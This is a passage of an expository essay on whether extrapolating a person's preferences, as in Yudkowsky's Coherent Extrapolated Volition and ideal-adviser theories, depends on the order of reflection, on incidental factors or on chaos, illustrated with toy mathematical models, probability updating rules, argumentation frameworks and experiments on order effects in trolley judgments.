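# Path dependence and butterfly effects in extrapolating human preferences

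## What it means to extrapolate someone's preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge, more time to think or a clearer head. Philosophers since John Stuart Mill have used this idea, which many of them call idealisation, to explain what is good for someone. Since at least 2004 it has also appeared in proposals for what a very powerful AI system should aim at. Any such proposal needs an extrapolation procedure, which fully specifies what the person learns, in what order, for how long, and when the process stops.

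The result may depend on the route the person takes, even when every route covers the same material, which is called path dependence. It may also depend on a very small difference at the start, such as the person's mood that morning. This is the butterfly effect of chaos theory applied to values. If either happens on a large scale, it becomes unclear what the phrase "what the person would want" refers to.

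### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If a friend knows this and gives him box A, the friend has done what Fred said, but Yudkowsky's intuition is that the friend has not helped him. Fred asked for box A only because he falsely believed it held the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the actual Fred that most people would skip the extrapolation and just say "Fred wants box B".

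Now suppose someone asks Fred what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. To answer, he would need years of education rather than a fact or two, would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky says that different "Everett branches" of Fred, the versions of him in the parallel histories of one interpretation of quantum mechanics, would probably write different AIs.

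He offers no argument for this, but it is a plausible guess because chance has many more opportunities to influence Fred during years of learning than when he looks into a box. Some preferences are still predictable. Yudkowsky thinks today's Fred would not want a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even if Fred has never seen a paperclip.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI follow coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Roughly, the AI should act on what humanity would wish if people had improved in certain ways, where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting procedure, to be used first to find out what people would want in its place. His definition, which he calls poetic, has eight clauses.

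- "Knew more" covers Fred and his boxes. The procedure corrects false beliefs and fills in missing ones.
- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
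- "Had grown up farther together" means that the procedure should model people influencing each other, and not a person who makes every decision "alone in a padded cell".
- The extrapolation should count "where [it] converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's course is still unsettled, the system should keep options open.
- Wishes should "cohere rather than interfere". This is no simple majority vote: a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%.
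- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say over which of their own desires go into the calculation.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

The definition doesn't specify the procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" and describes only as "something complicated". He points out that giving a procedure this label doesn't make it valid, since one could also imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant and read his wishes off the waving leaves. He also wrote in the same text that parts of it were already obsolete and that he might scrap CEV the following year, so the definition is best read as a sketch.

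He gave three rough measures of how well an extrapolation is going. Spread is how unpredictable or random the extrapolated volition is. There is spread if, for example, a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, rather than predictably wanting one or predictably not wanting one. Some of the spread may come from real randomness, and some from causes that the extrapolator does not know or cannot compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want a banana tomorrow if given one but would complain indignantly if not given one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

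Extrapolating an improved version of a person can raise or lower spread, the unpredictability of what they would want. Someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into many other decisions. A population's conclusions can also be fairly predictable even when each individual's are not. Yudkowsky imagines a system that cannot predict what any one person would conclude but is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He wanted the system to hold back where spread stays high.

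### Relatives in philosophy

Ideal-adviser accounts explain what is good for a person in terms of what a better-informed version of that person would want. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person confronts the desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines giving an ordinary person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because A may need information that A+ already has. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

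Part of the account's appeal, according to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), is that it makes a person's good depend on something in that person. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's version either has trouble explaining why its verdicts should carry any force for A or is circular. Railton himself wrote in a footnote that A can become A+ through many small changes of belief if the order of the changes does not matter in the end, and he admitted that this was a big "if".

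Reflective equilibrium, which philosophers associate above all with John Rawls, is a process in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they fit. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives an example. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, so he has to give one up. In Carlsmith's telling, Giovanni would give up the belief that the cases are alike. Another person could instead give up the belief that buying the suit is permissible and be just as consistent. Both would have reached a fixed point, a set of values that more reflection of the same kind would not change.

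Carlsmith examines a view of what value is, which he calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable, relative to a person, if and only if *and because* the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The attitudes might be desires, judgements or commitments, and the procedure might involve full information, long argument or the removal of inconsistencies. Carlsmith says the view has been something like his best guess, though he doubts it can supply the single authoritative standard some of its supporters hope for.

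### Evidence of value, or what makes it so

The words "and because" distinguish idealising subjectivism from a belief in objective value. A believer in objective value could accept the rest of the definition. The value of friendship might simply be a fact that anyone with full information would notice, in which case idealised attitudes would always match the true values. On that view the attitudes are evidence of the value, whereas for the idealising subjectivist they make it a value for that person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes the same distinction when he says that on subjective accounts a person's desires ground her good rather than merely track it.

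David Enoch uses an example, which Sobel discusses, to ask why a subjectivist should idealise anyone at all. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check their watch's batteries, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and checking the batteries would be pointless.

Two extrapolations of Fred might end with opposite views on how much the suffering of animals matters. If there is an independent truth about this, at least one of these Freds is wrong, just as at least one of two disagreeing watches must be wrong. The instability is then a measurement error. It may be hard to remove, but we can try the usual remedies of finding out what disturbed the reading, improving the instrument and taking more readings. Even if every version of Fred agreed, they could all be mistaken, unless idealised attitudes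 always converge on the truth. Carlsmith distinguishes a realism on which they always do from one on which they may not.

If the outcome of reflection constitutes what is valuable for Fred, neither of the two Freds is mistaken about his values, because there is no fact about them apart from what each concludes. Running the procedure more times would show how often Fred reaches each conclusion, but averaging the results would not bring us closer to a true value. There may be no single answer to what is valuable for Fred on this question, though all the versions of him may still agree on other answers, such as the one about the paperclips.

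It is not always obvious which side a theory falls on. Railton holds that the ideal adviser's verdict reflects a person's interests, though it can look as if the verdict settles them. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation give him an interest in clear liquids, and this interest explains what Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would want for him. Railton can therefore mean it literally when he calls the worry that full information might disturb the psychology under study a "measurement problem". Yudkowsky leans the other way. He thinks it unlikely that there is a grand unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and says that people will have to get the answer "by making the decision". Given quantum uncertainty, he says, a definite answer may not exist even in principle.

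A page on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, identifies what is right for a given person at a given moment with a fixed "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation on that person. The person can be uncertain about this constant, just as they can be uncertain about a distant digit of pi. But if the result depends on the route the extrapolation takes, there is a single result only once somebody has chosen a route, and on the constituting view no further fact about value determines which route to choose.

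### Incidental factors and new facts

Even a subjectivist can call some variation an error. In his reply to Enoch, Sobel gives the example of someone who wants to know which ice cream flavour she likes best. She should clean her palate between tastings, be about equally hungry each time and change the order of the flavours, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. These precautions give her an accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, and her liking then determines the answer. They don't presuppose that one flavour is objectively best.

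Toothpaste is an incidental factor, meaning that it affects the judgement but the person would not count it as a reason for that judgement. Mood, weather and the order in which someone read two books are usually incidental too. Some definitions try to exclude such factors from the start. Richard Arneson's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, is based on what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation with the relevant information "in a calm mood". What counts as incidental depends on the judgement and on the person making it. Rain, for example, is a reason to call off a picnic but not to change one's mind about capital punishment. The LessWrong page similarly uses standards the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", as a pattern of pixels that in effect hacked the brain would.

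A change of mind that a new fact brings about is different, and Fred's boxes show why. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave a model of such changes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The person assigns a value *u*(*w*) to every way *w* the world might be, and a probability *P* to each. The desirability of an option *X* is then an average over the worlds in which *X* is true:

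*U*(*X*) = Σ *u*(*w*) · *P*(*w* | *X*)

Suppose a diamond is worth 1 to Fred and an empty box 0, and he is 70% sure the diamond is in box A rather than box B. Taking A then has a desirability of 0.7 and taking B 0.3. When he learns that the diamond is in B, these become 0 and 1. His preference between the boxes has reversed, but *u* has not changed. He still wants the diamond, and he would cite its location as his reason for switching boxes.

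The order of learning makes no difference in this model either. After Fred learns a fact *E*, the desirability of *X* becomes *U*(*E* ∩ *X*), and after he learns a second fact *F* it becomes *U*(*E* ∩ *F* ∩ *X*). The result is the same if he learns *F* first. If every change of preference worked like this, a person who learned all the facts would end up with the same preferences whatever order they learned them in. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a wide range of apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion, result from changes in information, prices and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such models can cover every case, and also describes changes in the evaluations themselves. For example, someone who prefers mustard A to B and B to C might get tired of A and come to prefer C to A. That change alone does not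 determine where B now ranks.

The relevant kind of instability therefore requires two versions of a person who have the same facts but end up with different values. Some cases are hard to classify. Carlsmith's Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he imagined the lives more vividly, or saw them saved, he would want to donate the money. He would arguably have learned no new fact about what the donation does. Railton's idealized person, A+, has "complete and vivid knowledge", so on his account Denny was missing something. Someone who thinks vivid images sway people unduly would put the experience in the same category as the toothpaste.

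## How the same arguments can lead to different conclusions

Two copies of one person could read the same books, hear the same arguments and still come away with different values. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes how chance shapes people in ordinary life. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. They move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith thinks that idealised reflection might depend on such accidents too. Reading a certain novel before some other experience rather than after it might lead to a very different endpoint, even though the person eventually has both experiences.

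He doesn't say how this would work, but simple mathematical models can illustrate it. In these models, the person is in some state at each moment, and an argument is a rule that turns the present state into the next one. In the simplest case, the state is a single number *w* between 0 and 1, the weight the person gives to some value, such as animal welfare. Reflection consists of applying the rules repeatedly.

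The invented rules below treat a person's values as a single number, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic easy. They are useful for separating three kinds of instability that call for different remedies: the order of the arguments can matter, reflection can end at any of several stable points, and tiny differences can keep growing. None of the rules involves chance, but random processes can also lead people to different conclusions. One example is the Pólya urn, in which each draw makes another draw of the same colour more likely.

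### When the last argument counts most

Suppose that argument A, in favour of the value, moves the weight halfway from its present level to 1, and that argument B, against the value, moves it halfway to 0:

A: *w* → 0.5 + 0.5*w*

B: *w* → 0.5*w*

If a person starts by giving the value a weight of 0.4, hearing A raises the weight to 0.7, and hearing B then lowers it to 0.35. If they hear B first, the weight falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6. The two results differ by 0.25, and this difference is the same for any starting weight. If the person acts on the value only when its weight is above one half, the order of the arguments determines whether they act.

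Repeating the arguments eventually removes the influence of the starting weight, but not of which argument comes last. One pass through A and then B turns *w* into 0.25 + 0.25*w*, so the gap between any two starting weights shrinks to a quarter of its size. After five passes, people who began 0.4 apart are only about 0.0004 apart. The weight approaches 1/3 if each pass ends with B and 2/3 if each pass ends with A. In the long run, both orders produce the same alternation between 1/3 and 2/3, and the person's "conclusion" is whichever value they hold when the procedure stops.

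The order matters because the arguments get unequal weight. The most recent one always accounts for half of the result, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. An equal-weight average of the verdicts removes the effect. If A's verdict is 1, B's is 0, and the starting weight of 0.4 also counts as a verdict, the average is (0.4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.47, in either order. Someone who averages this way still moves halfway toward the first argument's verdict, but only a third of the way toward the second's, because they already have two verdicts by then.

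Averaging requires the person to remember how many verdicts they have heard and not to count a repeated argument as a new one. If repeats counted, someone who heard A nine times and B once would end at about 0.85. Each argument must also lead to the same verdict whenever it comes up, which fails if, for example, B is a reply to A and means little to someone who has not heard A.

### Several fixed points

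Now suppose there is only one rule, so that order cannot matter:

*w* → 3*w*² − 2*w*³

One way to read the rule is that the person tests their view by recalling three considerations and siding with the majority. Each consideration has a probability *w* of supporting the value, because people more easily remember reasons for what they already believe. The new weight is the probability that at least two of the three support the value, so the person ends up leaning further in the direction they already leaned.

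A starting weight of 0.49 falls to 0.485 after one step, about 0.42 after five and about 0.08 after ten. A starting weight of 0.51 rises to 0.515, about 0.58 and about 0.92 at the same steps. After twelve steps the two weights are within 0.001 of 0 and 1. The initial difference of 0.02, which a good or bad night's sleep might plausibly cause, has grown to nearly the maximum of 1.

The rule has three fixed points, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Those at 0 and 1 are stable, since a person slightly off either one moves back toward it. The one at 0.5 is unstable, because each step near it multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. Every weight below 0.5 is in the basin of attraction of 0, and every weight above 0.5 is in the basin of 1.

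Most people remain predictable despite this kind of instability. Someone who starts between 0 and 0.4 ends at 0, even if a mood shifts their starting weight by 0.03. The mood matters only for people who start within 0.03 of the boundary. If starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an observer can measure each to within 0.05, the observer can be sure of the outcome for about 90% of people. Halving the measurement error halves the share whose outcomes remain uncertain. Prediction may be harder with many values at once, because the boundaries between basins can then be long and folded, which puts more starting points near a boundary.

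Both 0 and 1 are fixed points here, so reaching a fixed point is weak evidence that a person has found *the* values that reflection supports. Carlsmith makes a related complaint about judging an idealisation procedure by whether a person would endorse it after undergoing it. He thinks this standard is too easy to meet.

### Chaos

The third model is a standard example from the mathematics of chaos, usually called the logistic map:

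*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

If x is a weight between 0 and 1, the map x → 4x(1 − x) can represent a person who overcorrects. A small weight grows quickly, but a weight near 1 seems excessive to the person, who then cuts it to almost nothing. Starting from 0.1, the weight goes to 0.36, then 0.92, then 0.29, then 0.82, and from almost every starting point it never settles. The fixed points, 0 and 3/4, are both unstable, so a person who starts close to 3/4 moves away from it. Reflection may therefore never reach a set of values that it would leave unchanged.

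If two people's weights differ by one part in a billion, the gap roughly doubles at each step on average while it is small. Thirty doublings multiply it by about 1.07 billion, so after about 30 steps an observer who knows one person's weight can infer almost nothing about the other's.

A change of variable shows why. If we write *x* as sin²(π*t*), with *t* between 0 and 1, the rule doubles *t* and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left and removes the leading digit. After 30 steps, the state depends only on the original digits of *t* from the 31st onward, which no realistic measurement of a person would include.

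Better measurement helps much less here than it did with two basins. An observer who measures the start a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten more steps of prediction, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. With two basins, the same improvement would cut the share of unpredictable people a thousandfold. Small gaps also grow throughout the range, so there is no boundary to avoid.

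A chaotic rule can still give predictable totals. If many people start at different weights and follow this rule for a long time, about 20% of them will be below 0.1 at any given moment and about 20% above 0.9. This resembles Yudkowsky's imagined system that can predict how many people would agree on something without predicting what any one of them would think. Such totals would be little use to someone who wants to know what Fred would value.

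### Framing and Giovanni's three beliefs

Order can also matter when a person reasons by strict logic and no argument has more pull than another. "Framing as Path Dependence", by Natalie Gold and Christian List (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2004), shows how. A framing effect occurs when someone decides differently because of how a problem is presented. Gold and List imagine a person who considers one proposition at a time. If what they have already accepted logically settles the new proposition, they follow the logic. Otherwise they follow their initial disposition, which is what they would say about the proposition on its own. Eventually they reach the "target" proposition, the one they have to decide on.

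On this account, a framing effect requires that different presentations lead the person to consider the propositions in different orders, and that these orders lead to different decisions on the target. The first condition is empirical and the second is logical.

The logical condition holds when the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that one consistent set of propositions they are disposed to accept implies the target proposition and another implies its negation. This can happen without the person ever accepting an explicit contradiction. They may have failed to work out what their beliefs imply, which Gold and List describe as a violation of deductive closure.

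Carlsmith's Giovanni believes (a) that he may not let a child drown to save a suit, (b) that he may buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and (c) that the two cases are morally alike. Any two of these beliefs are consistent with each other but rule out the third. If Giovanni considers them one at a time and keeps those he has already accepted, he will reject whichever comes last. If a fundraiser starts with the drowning child and then points out that the cases are alike, Giovanni will conclude that he may not buy the suit. If the conversation starts with ordinary shopping and then turns to the likeness of the cases, he will conclude that he may let the child drown. If he starts with his verdicts on both cases, he will conclude that the cases are not morally alike.

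There are six possible orders, and each belief comes last in two of them. An extrapolator that knew everything about Giovanni except the order, and thought all six orders equally likely, would give each belief a one-third chance of being rejected, even though his logic is perfect and he has only three beliefs. Giovanni keeps his earlier beliefs because he already holds them when the conflict appears, whereas in the weight model the last argument had the most influence. Psychologists have measured order effects in both moral and factual judgement, but an order effect alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

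Cyclic preferences can have the same effect. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she insists on an ordering without cycles and keeps the first two preferences she considers, she has to reverse the third, so her final ordering depends on which two she considers first.

With a fixed ranking of what to give up, the conclusion no longer depends on the order. If Giovanni always resolves the conflict by dropping (c), as he does in Carlsmith's example, he ends up with (a) and (b) in all six orders, even when he accepted (c) first.

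With more beliefs or commitments, the ranking gives the same result in every order only if the person also remembers what they have given up. Suppose someone ranks caring for their mother at home above taking a job abroad, and the job above buying a house in their home town. The job conflicts with both of the others. If they consider their mother first, they turn down the job and then buy the house. If they consider the job first, they accept it, reject the house because it conflicts with the job, and finally give up the job for their mother. They end up without the house, even though it no longer conflicts with anything they have chosen. To avoid this, they have to go back through the whole ranking after each change, from the top down, and keep each option that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones they have kept. The result then depends on the ranking, so a ranking that changes with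 the person's mood would make the result unstable again.

### Learning from uncertain evidence

Giovanni accepts or rejects each belief outright. For someone who believes things to a degree, the usual model of learning is Bayesian conditioning. When they learn that *E* is true, they replace the probability of every hypothesis *H* with *p*(*H* | *E*). Conditioning commutes, so the order of learning makes no difference, as with the facts that Fred learned.

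Conditioning requires the person to become certain of *E*, and experience often falls short of that. Richard Jeffrey, whose model of preference appeared earlier, proposed a rule for such cases. Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that an experience leads the person to give them the new probabilities *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. Jeffrey's rule, also called Jeffrey conditioning, then sets the new probability of any proposition *H* at

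*q*(*H*) = Σ *e*ᵢ · *p*(*H* | *E*ᵢ)

The person changes their mind about the possibilities but keeps their views about what would follow from each.

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. If someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it is positive, Jeffrey's rule averages these two probabilities with weights of 80% and 20%, which gives about 12%.

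The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method gives about 3%. It treats the glimpse as evidence that is four times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative, and combines this with the rarity of positive results, which are about 6% of all tests. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction, in which the person adjusts to a new state of affairs, and Pearl's method as improvement, in which they combine new evidence with what they already believed.

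The order in which evidence arrives can change the conclusion under Jeffrey's rule, but not under Pearl's method. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) illustrates this with two pieces of evidence that conflict about the same variable. In the medical example, suppose one look in the dark makes the person 80% sure of a positive result and another makes them 30% sure. Under Jeffrey's rule, the later figure replaces the earlier one, so the probability of disease ends at about 5% if the 30% comes last and about 12% if the 80% does. Pearl's method multiplies the strengths of the two looks and gives about 1.6% in either order. *Uncertain Evidence* also suggests that Jeffrey's approach might avoid the problem by mixing the two inputs and updating on them together, much like averaging the verdicts of arguments A and B.

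Order can matter even when the inputs don't conflict. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner reworks an example of Jeffrey's with two related yes-or-no questions, *E* and *F*. At first the probability of *E* is 30% and that of *F* is 50%. One experience sets *E* to 50%, and another sets *F* to 50%. If *E* is set first, setting *F* then moves *E* to about 49%. If *F* is set first, nothing changes because it is already at 50%, but setting *E* then moves *F* to about 45%. The mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that the two orders give the same result if and only if revising either question leaves the probabilities on the other unchanged.

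Whether this is a defect in Jeffrey's rule depends on what counts as learning the same thing twice. In letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that a new probability such as 80% reflects everything the person knows, including old evidence. Someone who begins almost certain that a test is negative needs much stronger evidence to reach 80% than someone who begins at 75%. So the "same" look in the medical example is stronger evidence in one order than in the other.

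In 1978 Hartry Field found a better measure, the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. Wagner (2002) developed it in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*. If the first look raises the probability of a positive result to 80% and the second lowers it to 30%, the first multiplies the odds by about 64 and the second multiplies them by about 0.11. Applying the same factors in the reverse order lowers the probability from 6% to 0.7% and then raises it to 30%, the same final value, because multiplication commutes. Wagner concludes that the failure of Jeffrey's rule to commute has "caused much unjustified concern".

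Using odds rather than probabilities matters because multiplying any odds by a positive number gives valid odds, while doubling a probability gives a valid probability only if the original is at most one half. Jeffrey tried to use ratios of new to old probabilities, but Wagner shows that in the example with *E* and *F* this produces an intermediate stage where the probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.

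Whether order matters in extrapolation then depends on whether an argument has a fixed strength. Order doesn't matter if each argument works like a Bayes factor, but if arguments work like instructions to adopt a particular confidence, such as 80%, the last one determines the result. The philosopher Daniel Garber raised another problem for Field in 1980. If one glimpse always multiplies the odds by the same factor, repeating that glimpse drives the person towards certainty. From even odds, five repetitions of a factor of 4 give odds of more than 1,000 to 1. Wagner answers that Field's mathematics doesn't need his physical picture of a stimulus with a constant effect. A procedure for extrapolating someone's values would still have to recognise when an argument is repeated, which may be difficult when the second version is a paraphrase of the first.

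Some sensitivity to order is reasonable. Jacobs compares "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" with the same two statements in reverse. The two versions suggest different stories because readers take the order of telling as a clue to the order of events. Averaging over both orders would be a mistake because it would discard that information.

### How one more argument can remove a conclusion

Some arguments bear on a conclusion indirectly, by attacking other arguments, so their effect depends on what else the person has considered. Abstract argumentation, a field of AI research that began with the work of Phan Minh Dung, ignores what arguments are about and represents each one as a point and each attack as an arrow. A "semantics" is a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. Under most of the standard semantics, accepted arguments can't attack each other, and any argument that attacks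 one of them must be attacked by at least one of them.

Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, start with two arguments, *a* and *b*, where *a* attacks *b*. Nothing attacks *a*, so the person accepts *a* and rejects *b*. Then they hear a third argument, *c*, which attacks *a* and which *b* attacks. The attacks now run in a circle:

*a* → *b* → *c* → *a*

To keep *a*, the person needs an answer to *c*, but the only answer is *b*, which *a* attacks. The same problem arises for *b* and *c*, so under many semantics the person accepts nothing. The new argument then removes their conclusion without establishing another, and is not accepted either.

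*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) calls a change "destructive" when it leaves a person who had accepted some arguments with none, and identifies when adding one argument does this under the cautious "grounded" semantics. In this semantics, a person first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that these defend, and so on. Adding an argument is destructive exactly when the new argument attacks every previously unattacked argument and is itself attacked. A person could have a thousand conclusions that all rest on a single unattacked premise, and one objection to that premise could leave them with none, provided that something also attacks the objection.

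Kampik and Nieves regard this as a breach of reference independence, a principle from economics. It says that if new options appear and a person chooses none of them, their choice among the old options should stay the same. They cite a grocery-store study by Doyle and colleagues in which shoppers violated this principle. A cheaper brand of baked beans had 19% of sales. After the shop added a smaller can of that brand at the same price, the original can's share rose to 33%, although almost nobody bought the smaller one.

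It is less clear that the person who gives up *a* has made a mistake. They have met an objection they cannot answer without abandoning *a*, so suspending judgement seems sensible. Kampik and Nieves treat rejected and undecided arguments alike, which makes the change look more like a reversal of preference than it may be. They also say the principle need not hold in every application, and give the example of a consultant who initially sees no argument against launching a product. She then gathers opinions from managers, including one against the launch, and these opinions attack each other in a circle. She can no longer recommend the launch, even though she accepts none of the new arguments. A client who needs a decision today may find this unhelpful, but it accurately reflects that the arguments are unresolved.

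A few semantics allow the person to keep their earlier conclusion. One of them, called CF2, lets a person caught in the circle accept any one of *a*, *b* or *c* on its own. This satisfies a weak form of reference independence, because someone who began with *a* may keep it.

The drawback is path dependence, since the order in which people consider the arguments can change what they conclude. A person who first considers only *b* and *c* accepts *b*, because *b* attacks *c*. Similarly, one who starts with *c* and *a* accepts *c*, and one who starts with *a* and *b* accepts *a*. If each keeps their conclusion when they learn the remaining argument, three people who know the same three arguments hold three different views. Under the more cautious semantics, all three would agree because they would accept none of the arguments.

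Once all the arguments are in, those cautious verdicts depend only on the arguments and attacks, not the order in which they arrived. But they do depend on when the process stops. If a fourth argument, *d*, attacks *c* and nothing attacks *d*, then *c* is defeated and *a* is acceptable again. Someone who heard the arguments in alphabetical order would accept *a* after two arguments, give it up after three and accept it again after four. However much agreement there has been so far, the next argument could still change the verdict.

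### Contraction, commutation and confluence

Mathematics offers several conditions under which a process of repeated updating is stable. Each of them excludes only some of these failures.

An update rule *f* is a contraction if it brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Formally, there is a number *k* below 1 such that for all states *x* and *y*,

distance(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ *k* · distance(*x*, *y*)

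Stefan Banach published a fixed-point theorem in 1922 showing that repeating a contraction leads from every starting point to the same fixed point, provided the space of states has no gaps. This rules out both competing basins and chaos. It also limits the effect of continuing disturbances. If a bad mood can push the person off course by at most δ at each step, then in the long run it can push them no further than δ/(1 − *k*) from the fixed point. With *k* = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, that limit is 0.04.

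Contraction doesn't remove order dependence when there are several rules. Arguments A and B are both contractions with *k* equal to one half, so after a long sequence of them in any order, a person's starting weight has almost no effect. But the weight is always at least 0.5 just after A and at most 0.5 just after B, no matter how many arguments came before.

Two updates *f* and *g* commute if *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every state *x*. If all the updates commute with each other, any finite collection of them gives the same result in any order. Multiplying odds by fixed Bayes factors works this way. But commuting updates can preserve or even magnify initial differences. If one person's odds start four times as high as another's, and both multiply their odds by the same Bayes factors, the first person's odds stay four times as high. The chaotic rule commutes with itself, as any rule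 does, so order doesn't matter to someone who only applies that rule, but it can magnify small initial differences until the person's conclusions are unpredictable.

Contraction and commutation together are enough for both purposes. If *f* and *g* are commuting contractions and *p* is the fixed point of *f*, then *f*(*g*(*p*)) = *g*(*f*(*p*)) = *g*(*p*), so *g*(*p*) is also a fixed point of *f*. Since *f* has only one fixed point, *g*(*p*) must be *p*, and the two rules share their fixed point. A on its own leads to 1 and B on its own leads to 0, so A and B do not commute.

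If every argument in a finite collection is a contraction towards the same fixed point *p*, the person approaches *p* in the long run whatever order they hear the arguments in, even if the arguments don't commute. For human values, this would mean that each argument, repeated on its own, would lead a person towards the same final view. That is a strong assumption about arguments on opposite sides of a question.

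Confluence suits cases like Giovanni's, where the person moves between distinct sets of beliefs and may have a choice of next step. A system is confluent if any two routes from the same state can be continued until they meet again. The routes may pass through different intermediate views, but any that finish must reach the same final view.

A large system has too many pairs of routes to check them all. The mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that it is often enough to check single steps. His result, known as Newman's lemma, says that a system is confluent if no sequence of steps goes on for ever and any two single steps from the same state can be continued to a common state. Giovanni's system meets the first condition, because his beliefs are consistent once he gives one up. It doesn't meet the second, because he can step from his three beliefs to (a) and (b), to (a) and (c), or to (b)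 and (c), and no further steps are possible from any of these pairs. A policy of always giving up (c) satisfies both conditions, because it permits only one step.

The lemma fails without termination. Suppose a person keeps switching between an optimistic outlook and a pessimistic one. While optimistic, they may settle permanently on having children, and while pessimistic, they may settle permanently on not having them. If two copies of this person diverge after a single step, they can still reach the same decision. For example, if one copy of the optimist settles on having children and the other turns pessimistic, the pessimist can turn optimistic again and settle on children too. Forks from the pessimistic outlook can be repaired the same way. But over several steps the two copies can settle on opposite decisions, and then they can never agree again. A procedure can therefore look stable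 at every step and still be path-dependent if it allows people to return to views they have left.

Confluence guarantees that each starting state has at most one final result, so Giovanni's present beliefs could not lead to two different ones. People who begin in different states may still reach different results. If Giovanni's mood this morning determined which beliefs he began with, the result could still depend on his mood.

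## What experiments show about order, mood and chance

Giovanni's mood can affect where his reflection ends only if it can change his judgments along the way. Psychologists and philosophers have tested what changes people's moral judgments by asking them questions in different orders, after a comedy clip, in a foul-smelling room, or again a week later. Order and wording have clear effects, but the best-known effects of mood have mostly shrunk or disappeared in larger studies. People also change some of their answers when nobody has tried to influence them.

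### The trolley problem in two orders

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem, a family of imaginary cases about killing one person to save five. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man.

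Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to more than 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Among the philosophers, 73% rated both actions the same if they saw Push first, compared with 54% if they saw Switch first.

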